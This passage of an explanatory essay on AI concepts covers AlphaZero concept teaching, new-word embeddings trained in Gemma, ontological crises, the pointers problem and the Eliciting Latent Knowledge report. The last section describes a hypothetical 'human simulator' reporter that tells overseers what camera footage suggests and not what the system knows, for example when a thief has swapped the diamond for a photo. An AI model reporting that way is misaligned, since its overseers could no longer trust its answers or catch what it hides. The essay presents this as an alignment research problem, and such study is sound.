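Schut and colleagues then worked with four top grandmasters, all former world champions. The players tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then took another test. All four improved at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position where most players would capture on the h-file with a rook, AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 so that it can regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn fixed ideas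 about which principles matter in which positions, while AlphaZero combines the principles more freely.

So a concept can be new to people and still be learnable. But four players are a small sample, and they could have improved partly by getting used to AlphaZero's general style. The study also taught them only concepts that another learner had been able to acquire in a test. It therefore can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge even a grandmaster couldn't learn.

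### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for the new ideas. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines will also need new words. They think a familiar word encourages researchers to assume they have found a familiar concept. If a network has a unit that responds to positive and negative reviews, calling it "sentiment" hides how it differs from what people mean by the word.

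They consider the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts automatically. They reply that models still react to tiny changes in a prompt that mean nothing to people, and that a system with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that we lack. Another objection is that a long enough description in English could express any concept. They accept that this may be possible, but say it would be awkward to describe a house every time instead of using the word "house".

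Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. The training data consist of prompts that contain the new word, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. All the model's other weights stay the same, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. They tested three words on Google's Gemma model:

- **Length.** They replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for long answers, such as 600 to 1,000 words. With the ordinary word, Gemma never met the length requirements. With the new one, many more answers did.
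- **Diversity.** They asked Gemma repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding a number chosen at random. Guessing at random would give a 69% chance after ten guesses. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more.
- **"Good" by the model's own standard.** Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Answers that were "extremely" good in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's scale, and answers that were "extremely not" good averaged 3.2.

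In the last test, the concept came from the model. Gemma wrote an enthusiastic recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in the new sense, but refused to give one when asked for a recipe that was extremely *not* good. It had never seen the new word combined with "not", so the refusal shows that the word could combine with ordinary English.

The model only learned human concepts from the other two words, which is useful for controlling it but not for understanding it. People haven't yet learned a new concept even from the word for "good", since "enthusiastic" and "not a refusal" describe most of what the examples show. In Lewis's signalling game, a signal gets its meaning from the rules that the sender and receiver each follow. Here the model learns its rule through training, but people still have to work out theirs from examples.

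### Instructions in the wrong concepts

A mismatch between concepts that is harmless in conversation can cause trouble when people tell a system what to do. In a 2011 paper on *ontological crises*, Peter de Blanc considered an agent whose goal refers to states in its own model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the old states may not exist in the new one, which would leave the goal undefined.

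Suppose an agent's model has only two places for Sparky, the gate and the garden. Its goal gives the garden a value of 1 and the gate a value of 0. A new model adds the path between them. De Blanc proposed matching the new states to the old ones, possibly with probabilities, so that the two models behave as similarly as possible. Each new state *s′* then gets the average value of the old states *s* that it matches:

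U′(s′) = Σₛ P(s | s′) U(s)

If the path matches each of the old places with a probability of 50%, its value is 0.5. The agent then has a goal again, but it may not be the right one. If the owner wanted Sparky in the garden because of its fence, the path should be worth 0, but the agent's old model didn't include that reason.

In 2020, Wentworth described a related difficulty he called the *pointers problem*. People mostly care about things they can't observe directly. Mary wants Sparky to be healthy, not just to look healthy when she checks on him. Her wish refers to a latent variable in her model of the world, and an AI system's model may have no corresponding variable. Her model may also include things that don't exist, such as a ghost she wants to appease. The system then has to decide what, if anything, would count as doing what she wants. If "healthy" is a natural latent, that would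 help, because any system that predicted the relevant observations well enough would have the information needed to find it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines what happens when people try to ask such a system what it knows. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the cameras will show. Its owners train an additional component, the *reporter*, to read the system's internal states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on all of them:

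| Situation | Direct translator: says what the system's own model implies | Human simulator: says what a person watching the cameras would believe |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault, and the cameras show it | Yes | Yes |
| A thief has taken it, and the cameras show an empty stand | No | No |
| A thief has taken it and put a photograph of it in front of the camera | No | Yes |

The owners want the direct translator, but the human simulator fits their training data equally well. A similar problem arose in the search for truth in a model's activations, when a probe picked up a character's opinion instead of the right answer. The two reporters are like two of Quine's translation manuals, except that there is a fact about which reporter is right, because the diamond is either in the vault or gone.

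Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising complicated reporters, and found a possible counterexample to each. If the system's concepts resemble ours, translating them may well be simpler than simulating a person. But if it represents the vault in a completely different way, the translation could be so complicated that the penalty favours the simulator. The difficulty of the problem in practice therefore depends partly on how similar the system's concepts are to ours.

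The evidence on convergence gives some reason to hope that AI systems share our more ordinary concepts, such as a diamond's location. The diamond affects the camera image, the weight on its stand and the reflections in the glass, so a system that predicts all of these probably has enough information to locate it. The owners would still have to get the reporter to use that information in the one case they can't check.
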